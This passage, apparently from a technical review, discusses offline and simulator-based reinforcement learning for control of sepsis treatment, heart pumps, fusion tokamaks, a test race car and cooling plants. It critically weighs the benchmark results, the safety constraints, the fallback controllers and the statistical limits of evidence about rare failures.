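Varied data make offline learning easier than it would be in a plant, where operators do not try clumsy actions just to add variety. NeoRL, a benchmark introduced by Qin and colleagues in 2021, therefore uses smaller data sets from cautious policies that vary little, and includes tasks modelled on industry, energy and finance. Qin and colleagues also compare each learned policy with the behaviour policy run without its randomness. If a controller scores 80, but only 70 when engineers add random variation to collect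 data, a learned policy that scores 78 beats the data but is worse than the original controller. On many NeoRL data sets, offline algorithms lost much of their advantage under this stricter comparison.

Cloning is also harder to beat when the data come from competent people. Kumar, Hong and colleagues found in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) that reinforcement learning can still do better if few states are critical, meaning that only a few actions there lead to a good result. The learner can then use rewards to identify which decisions matter, while cloning treats every recorded decision as equally important. They also found that, in long tasks, reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy data could beat cloning on expert data. Nobody knows how many decisions in sepsis care are critical in this sense, so a medical study needs cloning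 as a baseline to show whether its value estimates add anything.

### Sepsis treatment in MedGym

MedGym applies the same design to medical treatment. Wang and colleagues built a separate simulator for each of 110 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Each simulator combines simplified equations of physiology with a neural network fitted to that patient's records. A policy controls three continuous treatments. On the fixed schedule, it makes a decision every 4.8 hours for 96 hours. The main outcome measure is the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 (best) to 24 (worst). The benchmark also measures how long blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen, stays below a safety limit.

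The offline data do not come from clinicians. For each patient, Wang and colleagues trained a policy by trial and error in that patient's simulator, then recorded five episodes with small random changes to the doses. Three algorithms learned from such records. The first was a deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning without any conservatism, and the others were CQL and guarded CQL. Each learned from the test patient's own episodes, from those of ten patients with similar dynamics, or from those of all 100 training patients. The average SOFA scores of ten test patients after 96 hours were:

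| Algorithm | Patient's own episodes | Ten similar patients | All 100 training patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 7.81 | 7.74 | 9.34 |
| CQL | 6.55 | 7.57 | 6.98 |
| Guarded CQL | 5.82 | 7.00 | 7.06 |

The policies that produced the data reached 5.16, and no offline policy did better. The last column is the most relevant to a hospital, which has records of other patients when a new one arrives. In that column, CQL scored 2.4 points below DQN, but adding the guard did not improve the result further. Guarded CQL clearly outperformed plain CQL only with the patient's own episodes, which came from a policy already trained on the same simulated patient.

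A second split used 15 training patients and 15 test patients. The policies trained on all the training patients scored 9.77 with DQN, 9.08 with CQL and 8.87 with guarded CQL, so the advantage of CQL over DQN shrank to 0.7 points. Lactate stayed within the safety limit more often under guarded CQL than under CQL in the first split (90% versus 84% of the time), but less often in the second (75% versus 80%). Because there were so few test patients and most standard deviations were above one SOFA point, the MedGym results are stronger evidence for using some conservatism than for choosing one conservative method over another.

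An offline policy does not always do worse than one trained by trial and error. In a second MedGym environment, for patients with acute low blood pressure, guarded CQL trained on a patient's own episodes kept mean pressure at or above 65 millimetres of mercury 86% of the time, compared with 78% for the policy trained by trial and error on the same schedule. These averages also come from only ten patients, who varied widely.

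MedGym's scores are exact for its simulators, but the simulators are learned patient models. For one patient shown in detail, the patient's own model had a normalised prediction error of 0.31 on the data it was fitted to, while a model fitted to other patients had an error of 0.85. Wang and colleagues warn that matching one clinical cohort does not guarantee that conclusions will apply to real treatment, and they recommend the benchmark as a stress test.

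### Policies scored by learned patient models

Other medical studies train on real patient records. They cannot test the policy on those patients, so they test it on a model fitted to the records. The resulting score looks like a simulator score, but the policy's true performance is unknown.

In *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025) study patients whose hearts pump too little blood and who depend on a small pump inside the heart. Clinicians wean patients by lowering the pump level in steps as the heart recovers. The method, CORMPO, penalises combinations of patient state and pump level that are rare in the records, and rewards gradual weaning. The records cover 379 patients, with an average of 65.5 hours each. The researchers train a neural network on them, which they call a digital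 twin, to predict 12 measurements over the next hour.

One test of CORMPO follows the standard design. The digital twin generated 5,000 six-hour courses under an expert policy trained in the twin, CORMPO learned a policy from these courses, and the twin then evaluated it. CORMPO scored 1.22 for patient stability, compared with 1.17 for the expert. The policy's performance in this test is known because the twin that evaluated it also produced the data.

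In the other test, the policies learned from the real records, and the twin scored them over six hours:

| Policy | Patient stability | Weaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' recorded actions | 0.557 | 0.053 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.175 | 0.345 |
| MOPO (penalty for model uncertainty) | 0.373 | 0.042 |
| CORMPO | 0.687 | 0.173 |

Higher is better in both columns. CORMPO kept the simulated patients most stable, but behavior cloning had the best weaning score, so the ranking depends on how much weight each goal gets. The researchers defined the weaning score themselves and plan to have intensive-care doctors review it.

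The clinicians' row also shows the twin's predictions of how patients would respond to the recorded pump levels, rather than what happened to them. The twin's average error was 4.9 when the pump level stayed the same and 7.5 when it changed, so its error was about 50% larger at the moments that matter most for weaning. Tumay and colleagues chose the twin over evaluation methods that reweight the records, partly because those methods become unreliable where data are sparse, but the twin was trained on the same sparse data.

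Offline Guarded Safe RL (Yan et al., NeurIPS 2025) restricts both the actions in a course of treatment and the patient states it reaches. It classifies each combination of patient state and dose as inside or outside the data, and limits how often a policy is expected to go outside over the whole course of treatment. It also limits low blood oxygen and low urine output. The data come from 18,923 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III.

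The patient model predicts the next state from the most similar recorded cases. In this model, a policy trained with the limits on oxygen and urine but without the guard almost never agreed with clinicians, and it changed vasopressor doses by more than ten times as much as they did. With the guard, the same algorithm agreed with clinicians on 55% of decisions and changed doses by about as much as they did. Estimated mortality under the guarded policy was 1.38%, compared with 6.32% for standard care and 4.86% for CQL.

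A 78% reduction in deaths from different doses of two familiar treatments would be extraordinary, and the method used to estimate it gives reason for doubt. The researchers trained the policy and simulated its results with the same type of patient model, so errors that the policy learned to exploit can also raise its score. If the policy proposes a dose that nobody received, the nearest-neighbour model predicts from patients on the closest recorded dose, so the harm of an overdose may never appear. The guard makes such proposals rarer, but it cannot correct the model's predictions within the range of the data if a hidden cause has distorted them.

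Wanjari's sepsis test, which uses neither a simulator nor a patient model, measures how often the policy agreed with clinicians and how much higher the algorithm's Q-values were for its choices than for theirs. The distance penalty raised agreement in the last steps of treatment from 75% to 86%, but lowered overall agreement from 69% to 64%. These figures describe how the policy behaves on recorded states, but cannot show whether patients would do better. An algorithm that overestimates the value of its own choices would also show an improvement. The same method's Hopper score does not have this weakness, because it depends on whether the simulated robot stays upright.

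### How much conservatism is needed

A stricter method can keep a policy closer to the data and still produce a worse estimated outcome. When Yan and colleagues added their guard to CQL, agreement with clinicians rose from 79% to 91%, but estimated mortality also rose, from 4.86% to 5.53%. The guard removed a real benefit if the patient model is right, but that benefit may never have existed if the model is wrong outside familiar treatment. The mortality estimate alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

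Researchers also disagree about what a penalty should measure. The CORMPO study argues that penalties for model uncertainty, such as MOPO's, do not separate a lack of data from randomness in the patient's response, so they penalise a common treatment with variable results even when the records contain plenty of cases. To test this, the researchers added random noise to 80% of the transitions in the twin's data. MOPO's reward fell by about 11%, while the reward of CORMPO, which penalises only rarity, barely changed. This supports the argument, but only for one kind of noise and in a system that the researchers built.

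In a follow-up study, Tumay and colleagues tested whether better detection of unfamiliar data leads to better policies. Their method, GORMPO, trains a policy in a learned model and penalises predicted situations that are unlikely under the data. They tested how well five ways of estimating that likelihood distinguished real data from copies with added noise, then used each in GORMPO. For the robot tasks, they removed 22% to 27.5% of the D4RL samples from a designated unsafe region to make the data sparser.

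The GORMPO paper concludes that better detection generally helps when the dynamics are stable, but that a crude and very pessimistic penalty can be preferable when the dynamics are uncertain. The results on HalfCheetah and the heart-pump data fit the first half of this conclusion. On HalfCheetah, whose episodes all have the same length, adding the penalty with the best detector to a method without any conservatism raised the score from 64 to 90. On the heart-pump data, the GORMPO version with the best detector produced the most stable simulated patients, while two versions whose detectors imposed almost no penalty did worse. The heart-pump scores came from the digital twin, and no method was best on stability, weaning and smoothness at once.

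The evidence for the finding about uncertain dynamics comes from Hopper, where episodes end unpredictably when the robot falls. With a base method that already penalised uncertainty, policies trained with the best detector averaged 95.5, while those trained with the diffusion model, the worst at distinguishing real data from noisy copies, averaged 113. But each average covers only three training runs, and the best detector's runs had a standard deviation of 29.8. Two runs at 113 and one at about 60 would give nearly the same figures, so a single failed run could explain the difference. On Walker2d, where the end of an episode is also hard to predict, the best detector produced the best policy, although by only one point. The finding is therefore a hypothesis that needs testing with more runs and tasks.

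*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li and colleagues, 2023) found that pessimistic algorithms often still learned good policies when the true rewards in the data were replaced with zeros or with their negatives. Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism, which encourages a policy to stay within the data for as long as possible, and to the data, which often favour good behaviour. In Hopper, for example, long episodes are the ones in which the robot does not fall. A high benchmark score can therefore come from pessimism and well-chosen data, with little contribution from the rewards. Hospital records lack this pattern because a stay in intensive care ends whether the patient recovers or dies.

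Ni and colleagues (2025) use no penalty in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism*. They fit a range of models consistent with the data and train a policy to earn the highest average reward across them. The policy adapts to the system it is controlling, using what it has observed so far. On D4RL and NeoRL, this approach generally matched or beat leading conservative methods, even with simulated runs of several hundred steps in the learned models. This result challenges the view that offline learning needs either a penalty or very short simulated runs. But like the adaptive policies that Ghosh and colleagues propose, the approach depends on quick feedback and harmless first mistakes, which are available with benchmark robots but often not in intensive care.

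### Tuning the penalty

All the conservative methods have settings that control how cautious they are, and researchers often choose them by running candidate policies in the simulator. Tumay and colleagues, for example, chose GORMPO's penalty weight from a small set of values using 100 simulated episodes. The learner still trains on a fixed dataset, but the choice of weight relies on information from the simulator. In a hospital, the equivalent would be to treat patients with several untested policies and keep the one that worked best.

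Tuning in the simulator favours methods that are sensitive to their settings. Suppose that method A scores 40, 60, 90, 70 and 50 with five different penalty weights, while method B scores between 74 and 78 with all of them. After tuning, A ranks first, with 90 against 78. But a hospital that had to choose a weight without seeing these results would average 62 with A and about 76 with B, so B would be the better choice. Such differences between weights are realistic, since the best weight in Zhang and colleagues' simulated treatment problem changed with the quality of the clinicians' decisions.

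Choosing the penalty weight by scoring policies in a learned patient model avoids experiments on patients. But if a policy trains in the same model that scores it, the score cannot reveal the model errors that the penalty guards against. A perfect optimiser would then score highest with no penalty, so tuning tends to select too little caution. A second model fitted to other patients may reveal some of these errors, but not those in situations missing from both sets of records.

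Researchers can make the comparison fairer by using one setting, fixed in advance, for all data sets, or by reporting results for every setting they tried. Wang and colleagues used the same conservative weight for CQL and guarded CQL throughout the sepsis tests in MedGym. A hospital can't learn from either practice which weight to use for its own patients, so it would have to choose one by off-policy evaluation on its records. That kind of selection hardly helped when Qin and colleagues tried it on NeoRL.

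## Experiments on machines

Tests on real machines can measure the simulation gap, which the experiments in the previous section could not do because they tested policies only in a simulator or a patient model. In one design, a policy trains in simulation and then runs on the machine unchanged. In the other, the policy keeps learning on the machine, under limits meant to keep it safe.

### Closing the simulation gap

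Delay is a common source of error. If a model car drives at 5 metres per second and its commands take effect 50 milliseconds late, a policy trained without the delay brakes 25 centimetres too late. Friction changes with the floor and the wear on the tyres, and sensor noise makes a policy react to movements that did not happen. Missing physics is harder to correct, because no setting of the simulator reproduces it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) imitates this problem by training a simulated car in a model that ignores how the tyres interact with the ground, then testing it in a model that includes that interaction.

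In system identification, engineers fit the simulator to the machine by sending the machine known commands, recording its response, and adjusting friction, delay and other parameters until the simulator reproduces that response. The fit holds only under conditions similar to those measured, so braking tests on a dry floor are of little use for simulating braking on a wet one.

Domain randomisation accepts that some parameters will remain uncertain and varies them during training. The algorithm looks for the policy that solves

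maximise E_ξ[J(π, ξ)]

where ξ is a set of simulator parameters, drawn afresh for each episode, and J(π, ξ) is the policy's expected total reward under those parameters. Suppose the car must stop in front of an obstacle. At 5 metres per second it needs 1.6 metres if the friction coefficient is 0.8, and 2.5 metres if it is 0.5. A policy trained only at 0.8 might start braking at 1.8 metres, and would hit the obstacle at 0.5. If friction varies between 0.5 and 0.9 in training and collisions are costly enough, the policy learns to brake earlier, at the price of driving more slowly on good floors. It still has no protection on a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.3, where it would need 4.2 metres. Because the objective is an average, the policy may also accept collisions under rare settings, unlike the robust methods that plan for the worst case.

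A third remedy penalises the policy for going where the simulator is unreliable. For their simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues used SPiDR, which raises the safety cost of an action when the randomised simulators predict different next states. This resembles MOPO's penalty and has the same weakness, because all the simulators may leave out tyre slip.

### Tokamaks

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, an electrically charged gas hot enough for nuclear fusion, inside a ring-shaped vessel. Some instabilities grow within milliseconds, and the worst end in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma that can damage the machine. This makes trial and error risky, but physicists have good simulators for parts of the problem, and each experiment, called a discharge, is short.

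The first use of reinforcement learning for feedback control of a tokamak was at TCV, a research machine at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy that commands all of the control coils. Conventional controllers reconstruct the shape of the plasma from magnetic measurements, then correct its deviations from a target. The learned policy skipped the reconstruction and turned the measurements directly into coil voltages, as Felici (2022) explains. After training in a simulator, it produced several plasma shapes on the real machine. Axios' *This AI can control the fuel for fusion energy* (2022) reported that these included two separate plasmas at the same time.

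The simulator was less accurate in some conditions, so Degrave and colleagues used the reward, and rules for ending training episodes early, to steer the policy away from them. An episode that ends early earns no further reward, so the policy learns to avoid those conditions. MOReL ends simulated episodes for the same reason, but it identifies the unreliable region from disagreement between neural networks. These rules apply only during training, so on the machine a disturbance can still push the plasma into the excluded region, and the policy has little practice in bringing it back.

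Next Step Fusion, a company in Luxembourg, later tried a similar approach on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained policies to set 18 shaping coils every 250 microseconds. Their simulator combined the physics of the plasma with a model of the power electronics, and training relied heavily on domain randomisation. The starting temperature at the centre of the plasma varied between 1,000 and 5,000 electronvolts, and each coil current varied by up to 100 amperes. The researchers also added noise to the simulated sensors and based its size on real measurements. An episode ended if the plasma strayed more than 16 centimetres from its target. With a reward of at most 1 per step and a γ of 0.9, the policy could lose up to 10 points of discounted reward when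 an episode ended early.

The early policies trained on plasmas that cooled during each episode and received no extra heating. On DIII-D, one of them held the centre of the plasma in place for three seconds, although its training episodes had lasted at most one second. But the heating was stronger than in the reference discharge, and the outer edge of the plasma moved much closer to the wall. The policy also set the total coil current 15% lower. The early policies' errors in shape and position grew as plasma pressure rose, which is a direct measurement of distribution shift on a machine.

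Subbotin and colleagues changed the randomisation for a later group of policies. They multiplied measured temperature and density profiles by a random factor of up to 4 and held the results constant during each episode. The new policies kept their accuracy across all the pressures tested, which suggests that the choice of what to randomise matters. However, the improvement may have other causes, because the later policies also ran in a separate session and started from 2,230 recorded plasma states, compared with 119 and 1,898 for the two early policies.

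In 11 discharges with the later policies, the centre of the plasma was usually within 0.7 centimetres of its target. The vertical error at the X-point, where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself, was around 4 centimetres. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the remaining error mostly to differences between the simulator and the machine, since training did not control the distribution of current near the plasma's edge. Their statistics cover only the last 100 milliseconds of each policy's operation, not the moments just after it took over. They measure distance from the target, so they do not show whether the standard controller would have done better.

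For some instabilities, a simulator built from physical equations is too slow or inaccurate for training. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) study one of these, tearing instability, which breaks up the magnetic structure that confines the plasma and is the leading cause of disruptions. They trained a neural network on earlier DIII-D discharges to predict how likely a tearing instability was, then used it as the simulator for training a policy. The policy was trained to keep plasma pressure high while holding that likelihood below a threshold, and it did so in tests on DIII-D.

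The policy could exploit the network's errors, as with learned patient models, but Seo and colleagues could then run it on the real system. Observing whether the plasma remains stable gives stronger evidence than a low predicted likelihood of instability, which is only a model's output. Each discharge provides only one such test.

### Learned parts and fixed protections in PACMAN

Press reports often describe fusion control as the work of "AI", but only part of a control system may come from reinforcement learning. Researchers at Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory built PACMAN, a framework that connects different learned models to the control system of DIII-D. According to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026), most earlier machine-learning tools for fusion were stand-alone demonstrations. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga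 and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, describe five experiments with the framework, and only one of them used a policy trained by reinforcement learning:

| Purpose | Learned component | What decides the action |
|---|---|---|
| Control pressure and internal heat barriers | Policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator | The policy, within fixed limits |
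| Avoid tearing instability | Predictor of its probability | Threshold rules that redirect microwave beams |
| Anticipate bursts at the plasma's edge | Predictor of their probability | A separate algorithm outside PACMAN |
| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Detector of the waves | A proportional rule that adjusts beam power |
| Reach target profiles of rotation and density | Network that simplifies the plasma's state | An optimiser that plans ahead with a model |

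The reinforcement-learned controller has two layers. One network assesses the heat barriers and selects one of three policies, and that policy sets the power of the particle beams and the microwaves. Rothstein and colleagues say that the controller trained "offline", meaning in a simulator before the experiment rather than from a fixed set of records. The controller ran every 50 milliseconds, while the profile controller ran every 20 and the edge-burst predictor every 2.

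The tearing controller acts on predictions using set thresholds instead of a learned policy. When the predicted probability of an instability exceeds 10%, the controller turns one microwave source towards the part of the plasma where the instability would form. At 20%, it turns a second source there too. Operators can read and change these thresholds more easily than the weights of a neural network. *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, 2026) reports that a predictor of this kind gives more than 500 milliseconds of warning. Redirecting a microwave beam takes around 100 milliseconds to affect the plasma, so there should be time to act if the warning is correct.

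PACMAN adds fixed protections around all these components. A model does not run if an essential measurement is missing or invalid. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same device, PACMAN sends neither and informs the operators. Finally, it limits each command to a set range.

Even with these protections, a permitted beam power can drive an unstable plasma towards a disruption, because limits on commands do not define which plasma states are safe. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing may sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest that future versions could shut the plasma down in a controlled way instead. They also consider PACMAN too slow for some vertical movements of the plasma, which can cause a disruption in under a millisecond. Subbotin and colleagues propose that the machine's protection system take over from the policy if the plasma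 leaves the range of conditions covered in training.

### Learning on the machine

A policy that stops learning before deployment cannot correct errors from its simulator. SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, continues learning after deployment. It starts from a cautious prior policy and is designed to improve on it. The prior policy may come from a simulator or from recorded data, but it must be safe under every model of the system that the designers consider plausible.

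At each step, a second policy proposes an action. SOOPER allows it only if

(cost so far) + (cautious estimate of future cost) < d

where d is the cost budget for the episode. The estimate assumes that the prior policy takes over after the proposed action, and includes a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose the budget is 15 and the car has already incurred a cost of 4. If the estimated future cost is 7 and the uncertainty penalty is 5, the total is 16, so the prior policy takes control. The rule works like a safety filter, but it protects a budget for expected cost rather than a safe set.

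SOOPER trains the second policy in a learned model of the car. A simulated episode ends when the prior policy would have to take over, and the second policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would get from that point on. Avoiding a takeover therefore benefits the second policy only if it can do better than the prior policy. Each real drive adds data, which shrinks the uncertainty penalty, so SOOPER can allow actions it previously rejected.

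The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost was the car's kinetic energy when it hit a tyre, so a crash at high speed counted for much more than a light touch. Leaving the test area also added to the cost. Wendl and colleagues repeated the training five times, starting from a prior policy trained in a simulator. By the end, the car earned roughly twice the prior policy's reward, and they report that it met the cost constraint throughout.

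They then repeated the experiment with a prior policy trained with MOPO on 25,000 recorded transitions of the real car, roughly ten minutes of data. They added uncertainty penalties to both reward and cost. Five more training runs again improved the reward while meeting the constraint. In this case, conservative offline learning produced a starting point good enough for further learning on a real machine. However, the earlier simulator-trained policy had collected the recorded drives, so the experiment still depended on a reasonably safe controller.

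*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of car and task but applies the cost limit differently. Its algorithm, SBSRL, keeps several models of the car that are consistent with the data and requires the policy to stay within the limit in each of them. If the limit is 15 and five models predict costs of 5, 8, 10, 12 and 30, SBSRL rejects the policy because one model predicts 30, even though the average is only 13. SBSRL also requires the policy to visit enough uncertain situations to learn something, unless no safe policy can do so.

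The hardware version used five neural networks and began with 25,000 real transitions from a safe but mediocre policy. To cope with delays, the policy received the last five measurements and commands. Vignola and colleagues did three training runs of 75 episodes each. SBSRL increased the reward and kept the cost within the budget of 15, which allowed minor contact with the tyres. A version that applied the limit only to the average of the networks' cost estimates incurred higher costs during training. This is direct evidence, though from only three runs, that accounting for disagreement between the networks reduced costs during training on hardware.

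The hardware comparisons leave out most rival methods. Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER on the real car only with its own prior policy, and Vignola and colleagues compared SBSRL only with its own less cautious version. In simulation, SOOPER met the constraint in all five tasks of its main comparison and performed at least as well as the rival methods that also met it. SBSRL later achieved higher reward than SOOPER in simulation while meeting the constraint, but it is unknown whether that ranking would hold on the car.

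Both algorithms limit only the expected cost of an episode, and both studies plot average costs across training runs, so one serious crash could go unnoticed even when the constraint is met. The mathematical guarantees require a correct account of the model's uncertainty, and Vignola and colleagues state that their proofs do not cover the neural-network version of their algorithm, which drove the real car.

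Both methods also depend on resetting the system after each episode, which is impossible with a patient or a continuously running plant.

### What a few successful runs can show about rare failures

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

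(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. It is too high for very small n, where the exact formula is better:

| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 225 | 1.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if all 11 of the DIII-D discharges used for the accuracy statistics were independent and free of disruptions, they would be compatible with a disruption rate of almost one in four. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 discharges without a disruption, or 150 days at an assumed 20 a day. A single disruption in n discharges would raise the upper bound on the rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

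The choice of n is often debatable. The SBSRL hardware test contained 225 episodes, which would give a bound of 1.3% if none had involved a serious crash. But the episodes within a training run share a car and much of their data, and the policy changes between them. If the danger is that training occasionally produces a bad model, the number of independent tests is closer to three, and the bound is 63%. A fault that affects one training run in ten has a 59% chance of not appearing in five runs.

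The bound also applies only to conditions like those tested. Each of Next Step Fusion's policies works with one wiring arrangement of the DIII-D coils, so successful discharges under one arrangement are weak evidence about another. Simulators can supply millions of extra runs, but the failure rate in the simulator may differ from the rate on the real machine.

Measuring how close a system came to failure provides more information than counting successes. The plasma that drifted towards the wall would count as a success if only disruptions mattered, yet it revealed a weakness in a single discharge. Engineers can also test the protections separately by provoking faults. If a policy fails in 1% of runs and the protection fails 1% of the time, both fail in one run in 10,000, provided the protection is just as reliable when the policy fails as at other times. A faulty sensor that misleads both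 would break this assumption.

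## Industrial plants

Cooling plants and power stations run continuously and store long records of their settings and sensor readings. Several groups have used these records to train policies, which they then ran on working plants. Meters measure how much energy a policy uses, but it is harder to establish how much the old controller would have used in the same conditions.

### Two commercial cooling sites

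*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems. The two sites were a university plant that cools several campus buildings and a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes the policy read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. The existing controller followed fixed rules written by engineers.

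Weather alone can produce an apparent saving. Suppose two identical controllers each use 100 units of energy an hour in cool weather and 200 in hot weather. If one runs in cool weather 60% of the time and the other 40%, they average 140 and 160 units an hour, so the first appears to save 12.5%. Luo and colleagues therefore alternated the policy and the fixed rules daily for three months at each site. They dropped the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and building load. The policy used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

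Among the plant studies discussed here, this one has the most careful comparison, but its savings may not hold all year. They were larger in cool weather and at low load, probably because equipment near full capacity leaves the policy few options. They also grew during the test, and Luo and colleagues suggest more data, software fixes and autumn weather as possible reasons. However, engineers had tuned the fixed rules beforehand, so an average plant might save more.

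### When logs hide the effect of an action

The team had less than a year of logs from the fixed rules, which always responded to the same conditions in the same way. Many settings hardly varied, so a neural network could predict energy use in the logs accurately from the weather and the load, even though its predictions barely depended on the settings. But choosing settings requires knowing how they affect energy use, and logs from a plant that has always run two pumps don't show the effect of running a third.

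Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time in a recorded situation and checking the prediction against engineering knowledge. For example, two chillers should use more energy than one at a low load and less at a high load. The average error on a few dozen such relationships became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

Using fewer inputs helped, but the network still did not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The team then discarded the old controller's logs and trained only on data from the policy's own operation, although the logs were about ten times as large. About 5% of the policy's decisions were exploratory, and the team retrained the network every day. The savings came from a policy that kept learning on the live plant, so they are not evidence that logs alone are enough.

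Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, had met the same problem on the server floor of a large data centre. The old controllers kept the air leaving each cooling unit at a fixed offset above the temperature of the incoming water. A model fitted to the logs could learn this offset instead of the effect of the fans and valves. The researchers therefore varied every fan speed and valve opening at random for three hours:

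uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + vₜ, kept between u_min and u_max, with vₜ drawn evenly from −Δ to Δ

Here u is one setting, u_min and u_max bound a range known to be safe from past operation, and Δ is the largest change allowed in a 30-second step. The researchers fitted a linear model to the results, and the controller used it to plan the cheapest sequence of settings that kept temperature and air pressure near their targets. The controller carried out the first step and planned again 30 seconds later.

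Lazic and colleagues compared this model with two others, running each for about a day. The costs below combine fan power and water use, at times when temperature and pressure were close to their targets:

| Data used to fit the model | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Three hours of random variation | 110.2 |
| A week of ordinary logs | 117.9 |
| Three hours under a controller that always took the apparently best action | 140.4 |

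Cooling with the model trained on random variation also cost the least in each of four combinations of water temperature and server load, although the week of logs contained 56 times as much data. Random variation also prevents hidden confounding.

The estimated saving over the old controllers was about 9% of the cost of cooling the server floor. But this estimate compares roughly one day of the new controller's operation with a week of the old ones', and the old controllers were cheaper when the water was cool and the load was low. Lazic and colleagues say a precise figure would need longer experiments.

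Other developers have used simulators to avoid experimenting on the plant. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes supplementing historical sensor data with simulated conditions that have not yet occurred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) trains its policy on models fitted to a test facility, because trial and error could overheat servers and shut them down. Such models can still be wrong about settings that have never been used at the facility.

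### Constraints and fallback controllers

At the two commercial sites, the policy had to respect 59 limits on its settings and 24 on later measurements, such as water temperature. The program could enforce the limits on settings exactly, but it had to predict the measurements. At each decision it generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, and ten neural networks predicted the results over the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit, it rejected a combination if

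average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions > limit

If the limit is 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.5 °F, the program accepts a combination with a standard deviation of 0.3 °F and rejects one with a standard deviation of 0.7 °F. Among the accepted combinations, it usually chose the one with the lowest energy use after adding a similar penalty for disagreement.

This check resembles a safety filter, but a 15-minute forecast cannot show that the plant will be able to stay within its limits afterwards. For instance, chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so engineers wrote separate rules for the number of chillers.

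The policy stayed within the measurement limits most of the time, about as often as the fixed rules did. Some limits were so tight that both the policy and the fixed rules broke them, and some conflicted with each other, which left the policy with no permitted action. The engineers had never needed to write down their limits so precisely, and they revised them during the project.

The fixed rules also served as a fallback. The policy took control only after an operator switched it on. Control returned to the fixed rules automatically if the policy broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. Staff could also switch the policy off at any time, and only a person could switch it on again. The building management system separately checked each command and could change it before it reached the equipment. An interlock is a protection that blocks a dangerous command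 or stops a machine, regardless of which controller is in charge.

A fallback controller has to take over in time and depends on correct measurements. At one point a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main supply sensor, and the policy learned to set that chiller to 47 °F to get 45 °F at the main sensor. This saved energy and stayed within the limit. But if the main sensor had been reading too low instead, the water would have been too warm and the automatic check would not have detected this.

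A fallback can also make savings look larger than they are. If the fallback takes over mainly in difficult weather, the policy runs mostly in easier conditions, so a fair comparison has to include the hours under the fallback too.

### Offline training for a working data centre

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China without experimenting on the plant during training. They had about 20 months of logs for room A and 15 for room B, or roughly 180,000 and 140,000 records. A policy set the fan speed and water valve of up to 11 cooling units per room. In simplified form, training maximised

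λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − (time-symmetry error)

where a is the logged action and λ sets the weight of the estimated value. The squared term makes a fan speed that differs from the logged one by ten points cost a hundred times as much as a difference of one point. The last term comes from two learned models, one predicting the next state and the other running the change backwards. Physical laws allow both directions, so disagreement between the models suggests that an action lies where they are unreliable.

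For each sensor, the reward included a temperature penalty of ln(1 + e^(T − limit)), before weighting. With T in degrees, the penalty is 0.31 one degree below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 one degree above it. This encouraged the policy to keep temperatures some distance below the limit, but the penalty could not block an unsafe action.

The operator first allowed the policy to control four units in each room, then six, then all of them. The policies ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024, and Zhan and colleagues report no violations of the safety or operating limits. Consecutive hours are not independent, but if they were, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.15% of hours, or about 13 hours a year.

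The reported energy saving of 14–21% covers only the cooling units inside the rooms. In room A, their consumption fell from 4.3–4.4% of the servers' consumption to 3.4% at best, a saving of about 1% of server energy. These figures exclude the chillers and cooling towers, but the policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly more, which could shift work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in water temperature or pump frequency when the policy took over, but they did not measure the chillers' electricity use in this check.

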